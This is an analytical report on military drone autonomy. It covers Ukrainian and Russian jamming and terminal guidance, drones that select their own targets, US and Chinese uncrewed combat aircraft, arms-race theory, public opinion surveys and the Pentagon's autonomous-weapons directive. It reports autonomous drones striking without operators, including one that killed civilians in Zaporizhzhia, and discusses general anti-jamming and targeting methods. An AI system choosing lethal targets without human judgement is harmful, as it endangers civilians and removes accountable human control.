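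An obvious defence against a drone is to jam its pilot's signal. A jammer transmits on the drone's radio frequency so strongly that the drone cannot pick out its commands. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer compared this to drowning out a song with a bigger speaker. Some drones fly on when they lose the signal, while others turn back to the last place where they had one. The officer's unit switches its jammer on and off to keep the second kind circling until they run out of fuel. The unit also spoofs drones, which means sending them false commands while posing as their operator.

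A jammer only affects the frequencies it covers, so drone crews could avoid it by switching their radios to another frequency until jammers covered that one too. By 2024 soldiers had jammers in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, and changing frequency was no longer enough. That July a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets only 30 to 50 per cent of the time, that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 per cent, and that jamming was the main problem (Hunder, *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems*). At those rates, most units need two or three drones for each hit, and a new pilot may need ten.

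### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight after a person has chosen the target. The pilot still flies the drone by radio, marks a vehicle or building in the video and locks on. A small computer on the drone then finds the same object in each frame and corrects the course toward it. This doesn't need radio, so the drone can continue if the link fails.

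Jamming favours such software because the jammer usually sits on or beside the target. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot and a jammer have equally powerful transmitters and are 5 kilometres apart. A drone halfway between them receives both signals at the same strength, but 500 metres from the jammer it receives the jammer's signal 81 times more strongly than the pilot's. As the drone dives, hills and trees can also block the pilot's signal. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the final seconds of the flight. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds.

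The pilot still has to see the target before terminal guidance can lock on. Vladyslav Plaksin, co-owner of the drone maker PG Robotics, told 24 Канал's *Останні 500 метрів війни* that the whole approach is at risk if the operator's picture is not clear enough for a lock. Terminal guidance shortens the period in which jamming can defeat an attack, but a jammer that blanks the video a kilometre from the target would still stop a system that can lock on only at 500 metres.

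Ukrainian machine vision of this kind dates to mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Dozens of military units now use one example, the TFL-1 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a test pilot locked a TFL-1 drone onto a moving car and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

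Russia's nearest equivalent in numbers is the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. Volunteers first built it in garages, and it initially cost about $300. It has simpler guidance, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Once the operator has locked on, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without recognising what the object is. CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025.

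The effect of terminal guidance on hit rates is harder to establish. The official who disclosed the low rates in 2024 predicted a rate of about 80 per cent for AI-operated FPV drones. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, has said that its modules, worth about $50, raise the success rate by up to four times. A fourfold gain is possible only for crews that start at 25 per cent or below, so it can't apply to the average unit of 2024. The demonstration for NPR took place in a field outside Kyiv, with no enemy present. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* had earlier reported that Ukrainian AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets.

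Modules are also few compared with drones. By late 2024 NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, had sold more than 15,000 copies of its targeting software, while each country was building millions of FPV drones. In September 2025 The Fourth Law and Vyriy Drone, one of Ukraine's largest manufacturers, announced mass production of FPV drones with built-in guidance. Azhnyuk expected most front-line drones to have something similar within six to nine months, according to *The Fourth Law* in Ukraine's Arms Monitor. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, counts more than 70 AI systems in use and over 200 companies making AI-enabled drones, but still describes fitting all front-line drones with AI as an aim.

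### The fibre-optic cable as a test case

Fibre-optic drones help to distinguish the wish to beat jamming from any wish for autonomy, because they avoid jamming while a pilot keeps control until impact. Each drone unrolls a cable thinner than fishing line that carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone, so there is no radio link to jam.

Russia first used fiber-optic drones at scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region. The troops depended on a single supply route, which Russia watched constantly with the drones. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* credits them with helping to force the Ukrainian withdrawal in March 2025. The drones also helped make Ukraine's vehicle losses in Kursk 25 per cent higher than Russia's. By mid-2025 Ukraine was copying the weapon, and within months it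 had approved more than 80 designs of its own. In March 2026 a Ukrainian officer wrote that neither side had yet invented a real countermeasure, according to UNIAN's *Противодействия еще не нашли*.

Fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). These drones resist jamming and keep a human pilot, and soldiers widely adopted them when they could get them. Soldiers wanted drones that hit their targets, and seem to have cared much less whether a person or a program steered them.

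Cables, however, add weight, which leaves less capacity for explosive and battery. Fibre-optic drones can fly more than 30 kilometres, but their warheads lose much of their effect beyond 15, according to a Bloomberg account in 24 Канал's *За переломом у війні на користь України стоять дрони нового покоління*. Software has its clearest advantage at ranges where a cable is impractical. Newer Ukrainian drones with AI can strike depots and command posts up to 150 kilometres behind the front.

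Radio links have improved too. In 2026 Russia was using long-range Shahed attack drones that relay one another's signals, so the link keeps working if Ukraine shoots one down. United24 Media's *Russian real-time guided drones destroy home of Ukrainian EW expert Flash* describes an operator in Russia directing such a strike in real time.

Jamming has even led Russia to put people back in control of its drones. The adviser Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that jamming had diverted about 40 per cent of the drones that attacked Kyiv in early autumn 2026, mostly by interfering with satellite navigation. Russia switched to radio control, which let operators guide drones to their targets, and in October it struck bridges and depots more effectively. Ukraine then developed a system to jam those radio signals as well, according to Dima's *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii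 rusești* (2026).

### Drones that choose their own targets

A drone that finds its own target needs no link to an operator after launch. Several Russian weapons are reputed to do this, but the quality of the evidence varies widely.

Russia's Lancet is an attack drone that can circle before it strikes. *Mutually automated destruction*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express, reports that two US officials said Russia was building Lancets that could pick targets autonomously. CSIS found less autonomy in the field. One operator described switching on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach, which amounts to terminal guidance. Footage reportedly shows a Lancet hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists thought the Lancet's manoeuvres looked like those of a human pilot. Lancets cost around $50,000 each and are much scarcer than Molniyas, with roughly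 400 Lancets launched in September 2025.

The evidence of autonomy is stronger for the V2U, a Russian drone with a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence published details of the drone's components in June 2025 and described independent search for targets as its key feature. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that early examples carried a Ukrainian SIM card and sent data over the mobile network, so an operator could have flown them. But in September 2025 Beskrestnov told the technology site Mezha that Ukraine had found at least three without a modem. CSIS reports that V2Us Ukraine intercepted that October and November also had no modem.

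A missing modem shows that nobody was steering the drone, but not that the drone chose its own target, since a cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot. The evidence that the V2U selects targets is its behaviour and its computer, which reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available object-recognition program. In one example from CSIS, seven V2Us in May 2025 left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. But a person may have redirected them, because the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still had modems.

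The best-documented case is a Russian Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators had sent it towards a petrol station, where its software was supposed to choose a target, such as a propane tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Investigators found no antenna for contacting an operator, and air defence crews detected no radio signals from the group of about six drones. The onboard computer was unencrypted, so specialists could read its terrain images and the list of objects it had been trained to attack.

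Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Kramer and colleagues, who investigated the strike for The New York Times, photographed Nvidia computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the devices were. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) noted that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in their article. It is also unclear how much target selection contributed to the deaths, since the drone never reached the object it had chosen, and a drone on a fixed course to the same station could have hit the same wall.

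Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described a test he had not attended near Chasiv Yar. He said ten quadcopters with no video or radio link flew to a section of the front and attacked whatever they found. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and says Kyiv has not confirmed it. According to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, crews later flew ordinary drones over the area and inferred that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck". Fedorov has since said that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea in 2026.

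Ukraine's official position is that a person makes the final decision on every target. This is straightforward to apply when a pilot locks on to a particular truck, but less so with long-range drones. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026), the defence ministry describes drones that navigate by comparing the ground with satellite images and lock on automatically when they recognise a designated type of equipment or structure. If the operator designates only "air defence launcher" and the drone finds one, the software has arguably selected the target.

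### Why makers keep a person in the decision

Makers leave out automatic firing partly for practical reasons. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, builds machine guns that detect and track people automatically but do not fire automatically. A company representative called Vadym told the BBC (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*) that the software might not tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one, since both may wear the same uniform. Vadym said the company could enable automatic firing once it had enough feedback from ground forces to know when it was safe.

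An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expected operators to remain for the short and medium term, because a drone that goes wrong during a 200-kilometre flight could threaten civilians or its own side. Recognition is also imperfect. The defence ministry says that Avengers Labs, its platform for training military AI, detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment shown in drone video. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* reports that the software's performance varies with weather and visibility.

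Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, called target lock "quite useful" because pilots often lose the signal just before impact. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, he said that people still had a significant role in every system in use, especially in choosing targets.

Most of these reasons would weaken if the software improved. The legal and moral ones, such as doubt about whether a machine can recognise a soldier trying to surrender, might last longer. Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, told the BBC that a person should make the final decision in such cases. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, but officials have discussed loosening the ban with defence companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian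 soldiers*.

Makers' forecasts are a poor guide to how soon drones will choose their own targets. Azhnyuk told the BBC in late 2025 that thousands of systems able to find and destroy targets by themselves could be in place by the end of 2026, but in October 2026 he told NPR that drones might make their own decisions about targets "some years in the future".

### What competition explains

Terminal guidance clearly began as a response to enemy jamming, but jamming would have created the same demand even if the enemy had no AI, so fear of losing a race in autonomy is not needed to explain it. Ukraine also has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and Livingstone (2026), *'We don't have infantry'*, reports that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line. A shortage of infantry would make automation attractive whatever software Russia had.

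Competition looks like a better explanation for independent targeting. Azhnyuk told NPR that if Russia used AI to make decisions in attack and Ukraine refused to use it in defence, "we've lost", because machines decide in microseconds and people take minutes or longer. This resembles the reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma, though Azhnyuk sells the drones. The argument is most persuasive for interceptors that must catch another drone in flight. When the target is a fuel tank or a parked launcher, a person has time to check the image before a strike, provided that the image gets through.

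The dates also count against a simple race. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, Ukraine tested independent targeting months before the V2U entered combat. Russia displayed the V2U at a military event in September 2024, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), almost two years before the Ukrainian test became public. The two sides probably reached the same idea separately, because each faced heavy jamming. Ukraine's later tests in Crimea may be a response to Russian ones, but nobody involved has said so.

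Russia invaded with aims that Ukrainian restraint over software would not have changed, so the war itself is not a security dilemma. The narrower structural danger is that both armies adopt weapons that choose targets less carefully than a person would. If Ukraine alone gave up these weapons, Russia would keep its V2U drones because they help it get past Ukrainian jammers. If both gave them up, the popularity of cable-guided drones suggests that neither would lose much near the front. They would lose more at long range, and neither could easily verify the other's software except by examining wreckage.

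Front-line units quickly see when drones fail and demand reliable ones, but this pressure does little to protect civilians, because the attacker loses much less when a drone kills bystanders in an enemy city than when it misses a tank. CSIS concludes that Russia has continued to develop and deploy the V2U despite civilian casualties.

Autonomous drones changed how the side under attack defended itself. Because these drones have no control link to jam, Zaporizhzhia has put up roughly 240 miles of netting and propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Ukraine's defence ministry advertises drones that can tell Russian decoys from real equipment. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to neutralise the advantage of Ukraine's new long-range drones by about December 2026.

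### What other armies take from the war

Any state that can buy hobby electronics can build something similar to the Zaporizhzhia drone. Its Nvidia computer belongs to a range that starts at $249, and US export controls on data-centre chips do not cover it. Ukrainian investigators have linked the computer to four families of Russian weapons. CSIS traced more than half of 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones to companies headquartered in the United States.

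Battlefield data is scarcer. Ukraine's Avengers Labs has 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, infantry and aircraft, mostly from combat, and the ministry has opened the platform to Ukrainian defence companies. More than 100 of them have access to a second collection, which focuses on aerial targets. Foreign companies learn from the war as suppliers. For example, Swift Beat, owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes autonomous drones and guidance modules for Ukrainian forces.

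Other armies are studying the war, which the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz called "a laboratory for the world". NATO officers took notice of fibre-optic drones in 2025, and the Australian Army Research Centre has urged Australia to build the war's lessons into its equipment and doctrine now. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists rapid adaptation among the core military capabilities that the war has made more important, and warns that countries that ignore the change risk preparing for an outdated form of war.

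These states are not under attack, so wartime need cannot explain what they buy. Some of their purchases reflect ordinary learning, but rivalry can also lead states to give weak evidence too much weight. Small Wars Journal argues that even disputed reports, such as the one about the 2024 test, can shape doctrine and procurement before anyone establishes the facts. Armed forces may also copy solutions to problems they do not have. Fibre-optic drones suit a slow-moving front where pilots can work within 15 kilometres of their targets, but they would be of little use to an air force planning to fight across hundreds of kilometres of ocean.

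## American and Chinese uncrewed combat aircraft

The United States and China are not at war, so they cannot examine each other's drones in wreckage, as Ukraine and Russia can, and have to judge them from parades, air shows, arms deals and factory sites. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed several models of drone that could fly autonomously beside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind, according to three US officials cited in a New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express. US officials then pressed American companies to move faster. In March 2026, the Californian company Anduril began building a similar-looking aircraft, the Fury, at a new factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. A defence official described the early start as part of an effort to close the gap with China.

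### What the Fury does by itself

The Fury is one of two jets in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, alongside General Atomics' Vengeance. Both are meant to accompany crewed fighters, carry sensors and weapons, and go where a commander would not want to risk a pilot.

According to Centrum.cz's *Dron Fury amerického letectva odpálil ostrou raketu*, an operator gives the Fury tasks, watches it and steps in if necessary, rather than steering it with a control stick. Software navigates, avoids obstacles and keeps to the flight profile. At an exercise in Nevada in July 2026, one airman learned to launch and recover the aircraft after a few hours of training, while other members of the team ran the mission using Anduril's software.

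Air Force officials say that a person makes every decision to use a weapon, according to Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026). If so, the Fury has a human in the loop and is not an autonomous weapon, although it does most of its own flying. In its first live-fire test, in July 2026, it launched an inert missile at a simulated target beyond the line of sight.

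Teamwork with human pilots is less advanced. *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating as a team. The F-35 pilots flew alongside the Fury but did not control it. Anduril is also widening the Fury's role. *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions* (D'Urso, 2026) describes checks that ground-attack weapons fit the aircraft, which was first intended for air combat.

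Uncrewed combat aircraft can fail even at basic flight. In April 2026, a Vengeance crashed because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics resumed test flights in May.

The Air Force buys mission software separately from the aircraft and has chosen six companies to compete for the work, according to OKDiario's *The US Air Force is building its first semi-autonomous fighter*. Because the Air Force can update that software without altering the aircraft, a Chinese analyst counting Furies on a runway would learn little about how much they can do without a person. American officials watching the Beijing parade had the same problem. Two US officials told The New York Times that China was developing systems for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input. That may be true, but drones on parade are poor evidence for it. Guesses from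 such displays can be far too high, as American estimates of Soviet missiles were in the 1950s.

### Whether the parade hurried the factory

The Fury cannot have been designed in response to the parade, because it first flew on 31 October 2025, too soon afterwards. The Vengeance had already flown in August. Anduril had announced the Ohio factory in January, eight months before the parade, and planned to start production there in July 2026. At most, the parade led Anduril to start production three months early.

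There are other explanations for those three months. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, lists several orders from President Trump to speed up weapons buying, including one from April 2025 and one on drones from June that year. Anduril also had a commercial motive, since a newcomer competing against established manufacturers had good reason to show that its factory worked. It began building in March 2026, before the Air Force had awarded any production contracts. Those came on 17 June, four months ahead of schedule, according to AVweb's *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*. Anduril says it is the first newcomer in more than 50 years to win an American fighter programme, according to NDTV Profit's *Anduril, General Atomics Win Major US Air Force Deal*.

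Pressure from officials and hope of a contract would have pushed Anduril in the same direction, so the defence official may be right about China. But the only public evidence that the parade affected the factory's schedule comes from one unnamed person. The gain was also modest. The first Ohio-built aircraft took 126 days and was finished on 27 July 2026. The type is still in development. The Air Force wants more than 150 aircraft across the two types by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually.

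The haste may matter more for testing. The first 150 aircraft are in production while both types are still completing their trials. This is a smaller risk than the one in Arland and Besk's model, because the Air Force can keep an aircraft on the ground until its tests are complete. But the Air Force will have to repair aircraft it has already paid for if a late test finds a fault, and a commander in a crisis will have aircraft available that have not finished testing.

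There is no public evidence that the Fury has changed any Chinese programme, so the evidence for a feedback loop is mostly about American responses to China. Intelligence officials say that American, Chinese and Russian operatives watch one another's factory lines. Steckler mentions reports that China is training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. This suggests that China is preparing for American military AI in general.

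### From Zhuhai to a new command

American concern about Chinese drones predates the parade. At an air show in Zhuhai in 2016, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison, and an animated film showed drones destroying a missile launcher. The display showed what China hoped to do as much as what it could do, since flying in formation is much easier than finding and attacking a defended target.

In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator, the Pentagon's best-known drone programme, which was supposed to deliver several thousand "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, according to Steckler, it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small munitions that circle before they dive on a target. A Switchblade costs about $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.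 In September 2025, a month after the deadline, Pentagon officials concluded that they were behind China.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was largely to blame. The programme had no budget line of its own, because Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, wanted to avoid creating new bureaucracy. The armed services supplied the money and insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the drones, and separate offices then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition. Units received the drones without new doctrine on how to use them.

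A much smaller project went faster. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for an attack drone called LUCAS, reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. Within a year, LUCAS was flying in combat in the American and Israeli war with Iran.

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to nominate a commander by 7 January and want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires legislation, but the two officials in charge of the project wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass any.

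They described the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", and named no rival. The plan seems meant more to fix the problems that made Replicator fail than to respond to anything China displayed, though rivalry may still explain why Hegseth wants them fixed within a year.

### Whether this is an arms race

Officials and journalists often call this competition an arms race, but the term has a narrower meaning in research on war. In his 1979 article "Arms Races and Escalation", Michael Wallace used it for abnormal, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by competition between them rather than by domestic factors. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in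 an arms race at more than 10 per cent, which can reach 20 or 25.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applied this definition and concluded that there was no AI arms race. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, accepted that the United States and China arguably had comparable capabilities and connected policies, but judged the spending far too small. By one estimate, the American military spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. AI spending would have had to grow about fifteenfold in a single year to raise the whole budget by 10 per cent. In October 2025 Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the share was still only about 1 per cent, and described the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition" over which military could make better use of the technology.

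American military spending has since grown sharply. Steckler puts it at about $1 trillion for 2026, the highest on record, and Trump has requested $1.5 trillion for 2027. If Congress agreed, that would be a rise of about 50 per cent before inflation, far above Wallace's threshold. But in the budget that The New York Times described in spring 2026, the Pentagon requested a little over $13 billion for autonomous systems, roughly 1 per cent of either total. The proposed increase is nearly forty times the size of that request, so autonomy can't be its main cause.

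Wallace's definition also requires abnormal growth on the other side. Some researchers think China spends about as much on military AI as the United States, but the budgets are classified, and similar spending would not show how fast China's had grown. Domestic causes are easier to find. Anduril's factory is supposed to bring 4,000 jobs to Ohio. Politicians of both parties lobbied for years to keep the Navy's troubled Littoral Combat Ship in production because thousands of manufacturing jobs depended on it. Politicians could one day defend the Fury for the same reason, whatever China does.

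Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, objects to the term "arms race" on other grounds. He told The New York Times that AI resembles electricity in having uses almost everywhere, and that nobody describes countries as being in an arms race over electricity. That is persuasive for AI as a whole, which armies also use for paperwork and maintenance. But there could still be an arms race in uncrewed fighters such as the Fury, because they are weapons that a rival can count, much as British officials once counted German battleships.

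"Arms race" can also be used more loosely to mean a build-up in which each side responds to the other. The evidence for this is again stronger on the American side. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which doesn't require any particular rate of spending. Scharre fears that governments will cut corners on testing if they believe they are in a race, so the choice of term may matter.

But Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that competing can be rational even when the other side will arm in reply. If China really is ahead, building the Fury three months sooner may be a sensible way to deter it. Scharre gives poison gas in the First World War as an example of a competition that both sides lost. Germany developed gas partly because it feared French work on it, and its use increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either a significant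 advantage.

### What slows adoption despite the rivalry

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as the main example.

| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that can run on small onboard computers perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | The Army paired Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, although some units had been leaving the drones at home |
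| Bureaucratic processes | Attempts to reform weapons buying between 1960 and 2009 brought only minor improvements |
| Political obstacles | Congressional committees have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer says that drones cost 100 times more to build in the United States, which restricts Chinese parts in weapons |
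| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain facing Houthi attacks put off an AI software update, unsure about using the system in combat |
| Human oversight | Pilots reported waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

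Several of these barriers are lower for the Fury than for a small drone. The Fury has room for large sensors and powerful computers, and Steckler thinks capable autonomy for such aircraft is probably close. Small, cheap drones still need much better models and batteries. The United States may therefore end up with a few highly autonomous aircraft and a great many cheap drones that people steer.

Steckler expects most of the barriers to remain high in peacetime, because the American forces have been pre-eminent for decades and feel no threat to their survival. A major war with China would lower most of them, but possibly too late. The United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and could not replace that supply immediately, however urgent the need. This is a problem for the simple model of an arms race, in which a government can speed up whenever it wants to. Even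 a government that fears a rival has to work through committees, contracts and supply chains before its squadrons fly different aircraft.

Steckler credits the rivalry with China and the war in Ukraine with building support in Congress for faster procurement, and parts of two reform bills became law in the defence act for 2026. A defence secretary can remove some barriers with a memo, but building a domestic battery industry takes years. In May 2025, for example, the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the staff and 80 per cent to the budget of its weapons-testing office. Pressure for speed may therefore weaken safeguards well before it relieves the worst shortages.

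Rivalry may not have motivated that cut, since the Pentagon reduced its whole civilian workforce by about 8 per cent that year. Haste can also come from within a programme. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, which crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. The programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

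Steckler wants the Pentagon to keep testing and human oversight but modernise them, partly because soldiers will not use systems they do not trust. On that view, thorough testing could speed up adoption. If fighter pilots left the Fury on the ground, as Apache units did with their Shadow drones, it would add nothing to American strength, however early it was built.

### Whether fear of rivals changes public opinion

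Officials in a democracy may find it easier to fund such weapons if voters believe that a rival is building them. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 39 per cent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48 per cent opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) compared this to how American defence officials talk about China.

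A shift of 14 points is large, but the question was hypothetical and gave people a reason to change their answer. An experiment avoids some of this difficulty by giving different people different information. *AI on the Battlefield?* reports an experiment with 2,500 American respondents. Those told that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons were more supportive of these weapons, whether the other countries were rivals or allies. An ally's weapons are not a threat, so fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may also find a weapon more acceptable, or assume that it works, if other governments want it.

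This is consistent with earlier research. In *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Horowitz described a study in which support rose when people read that the weapons were more necessary. The identity of the enemy may matter less. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that found no significant difference in support whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. However, the experiment was about using the weapons against an enemy, not keeping up with a competitor.

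The largest of these surveys found a smaller role for rivalry. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, and measured support for six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The best predictor of support was the belief that AI is good for society. Each additional point on that measure was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each additional point of readiness to use military force.

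Distrust of a rival mattered only in some countries. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, each point of distrust towards Russia went with 0.04 or 0.05 points more support for military AI. That is at most about 0.3 points across the whole scale, compared with 2.7 for belief in AI's benefits. Trust in China made no clear difference in any country, including the United States.

People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that some respondents may reason as states do in a security dilemma, and want their own army to have a dangerous technology because others will have it. People who rate AI as risky may also simply think it is important. The survey recorded opinions at only one moment, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

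In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults for ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, only 21 per cent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 per cent preferred research alone. Slightly more than half were very concerned about weapons that fire without human involvement (54 per cent) and about other countries using military AI against the United States (53 per cent).

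In the experiment with 2,500 Americans, competition from other countries made people more willing to develop the weapons but did not change their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. A government that points to China to justify the Fury could therefore still find public backing for talks with China about controlling such aircraft.

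## The Pentagon's 2026 rules on AI speed and human control

Air Force officials promise that a person will make every decision to use the Fury's weapons, but no general Pentagon rule requires this. Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, neither bans them nor requires a human in the loop, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In 2026 the Trump administration issued three documents relevant to the directive: a memo on speed in January, a targeting doctrine in April and a presidential memorandum in June. All three refer to America's adversaries or competitors.

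### What the directive requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An official quoted in the Pentagon's announcement called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

An autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice, in addition to the usual checks. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must approve it again.

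The reviewers first check that the design allows human judgement, limits risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must stop the attack or request more input from its operator. By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

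Many weapons do not need these approvals. The table applies the directive to some examples from earlier sections.

| Weapon or software | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot locks on to one truck before terminal guidance takes over | No | The operator selected the target |
| Drone sent to find and attack any air defence launcher | Yes | Naming a type of target does not count as selecting one |
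| Ship's gun that fires at incoming drones while an officer can stop it | No | The directive exempts supervised defence of crewed vessels against equipment |
| Stand-alone program that ranks buildings for attack | No | The directive covers only weapon systems |

In the invented strait, Arland put the ship's gun on automatic. Under the American directive, its navy could have done this without a senior review. The exemption makes sense because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, but the pressure to match a rival's speed is especially strong for this kind of weapon.

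Decision-support systems are a larger gap in the rules, since they may influence far more strikes than autonomous weapons do. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by the people who command and operate it. Its glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not this phrase. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level varies between weapons, kinds of war and even functions within one weapon. The judgement can concern when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not involve control over each shot.

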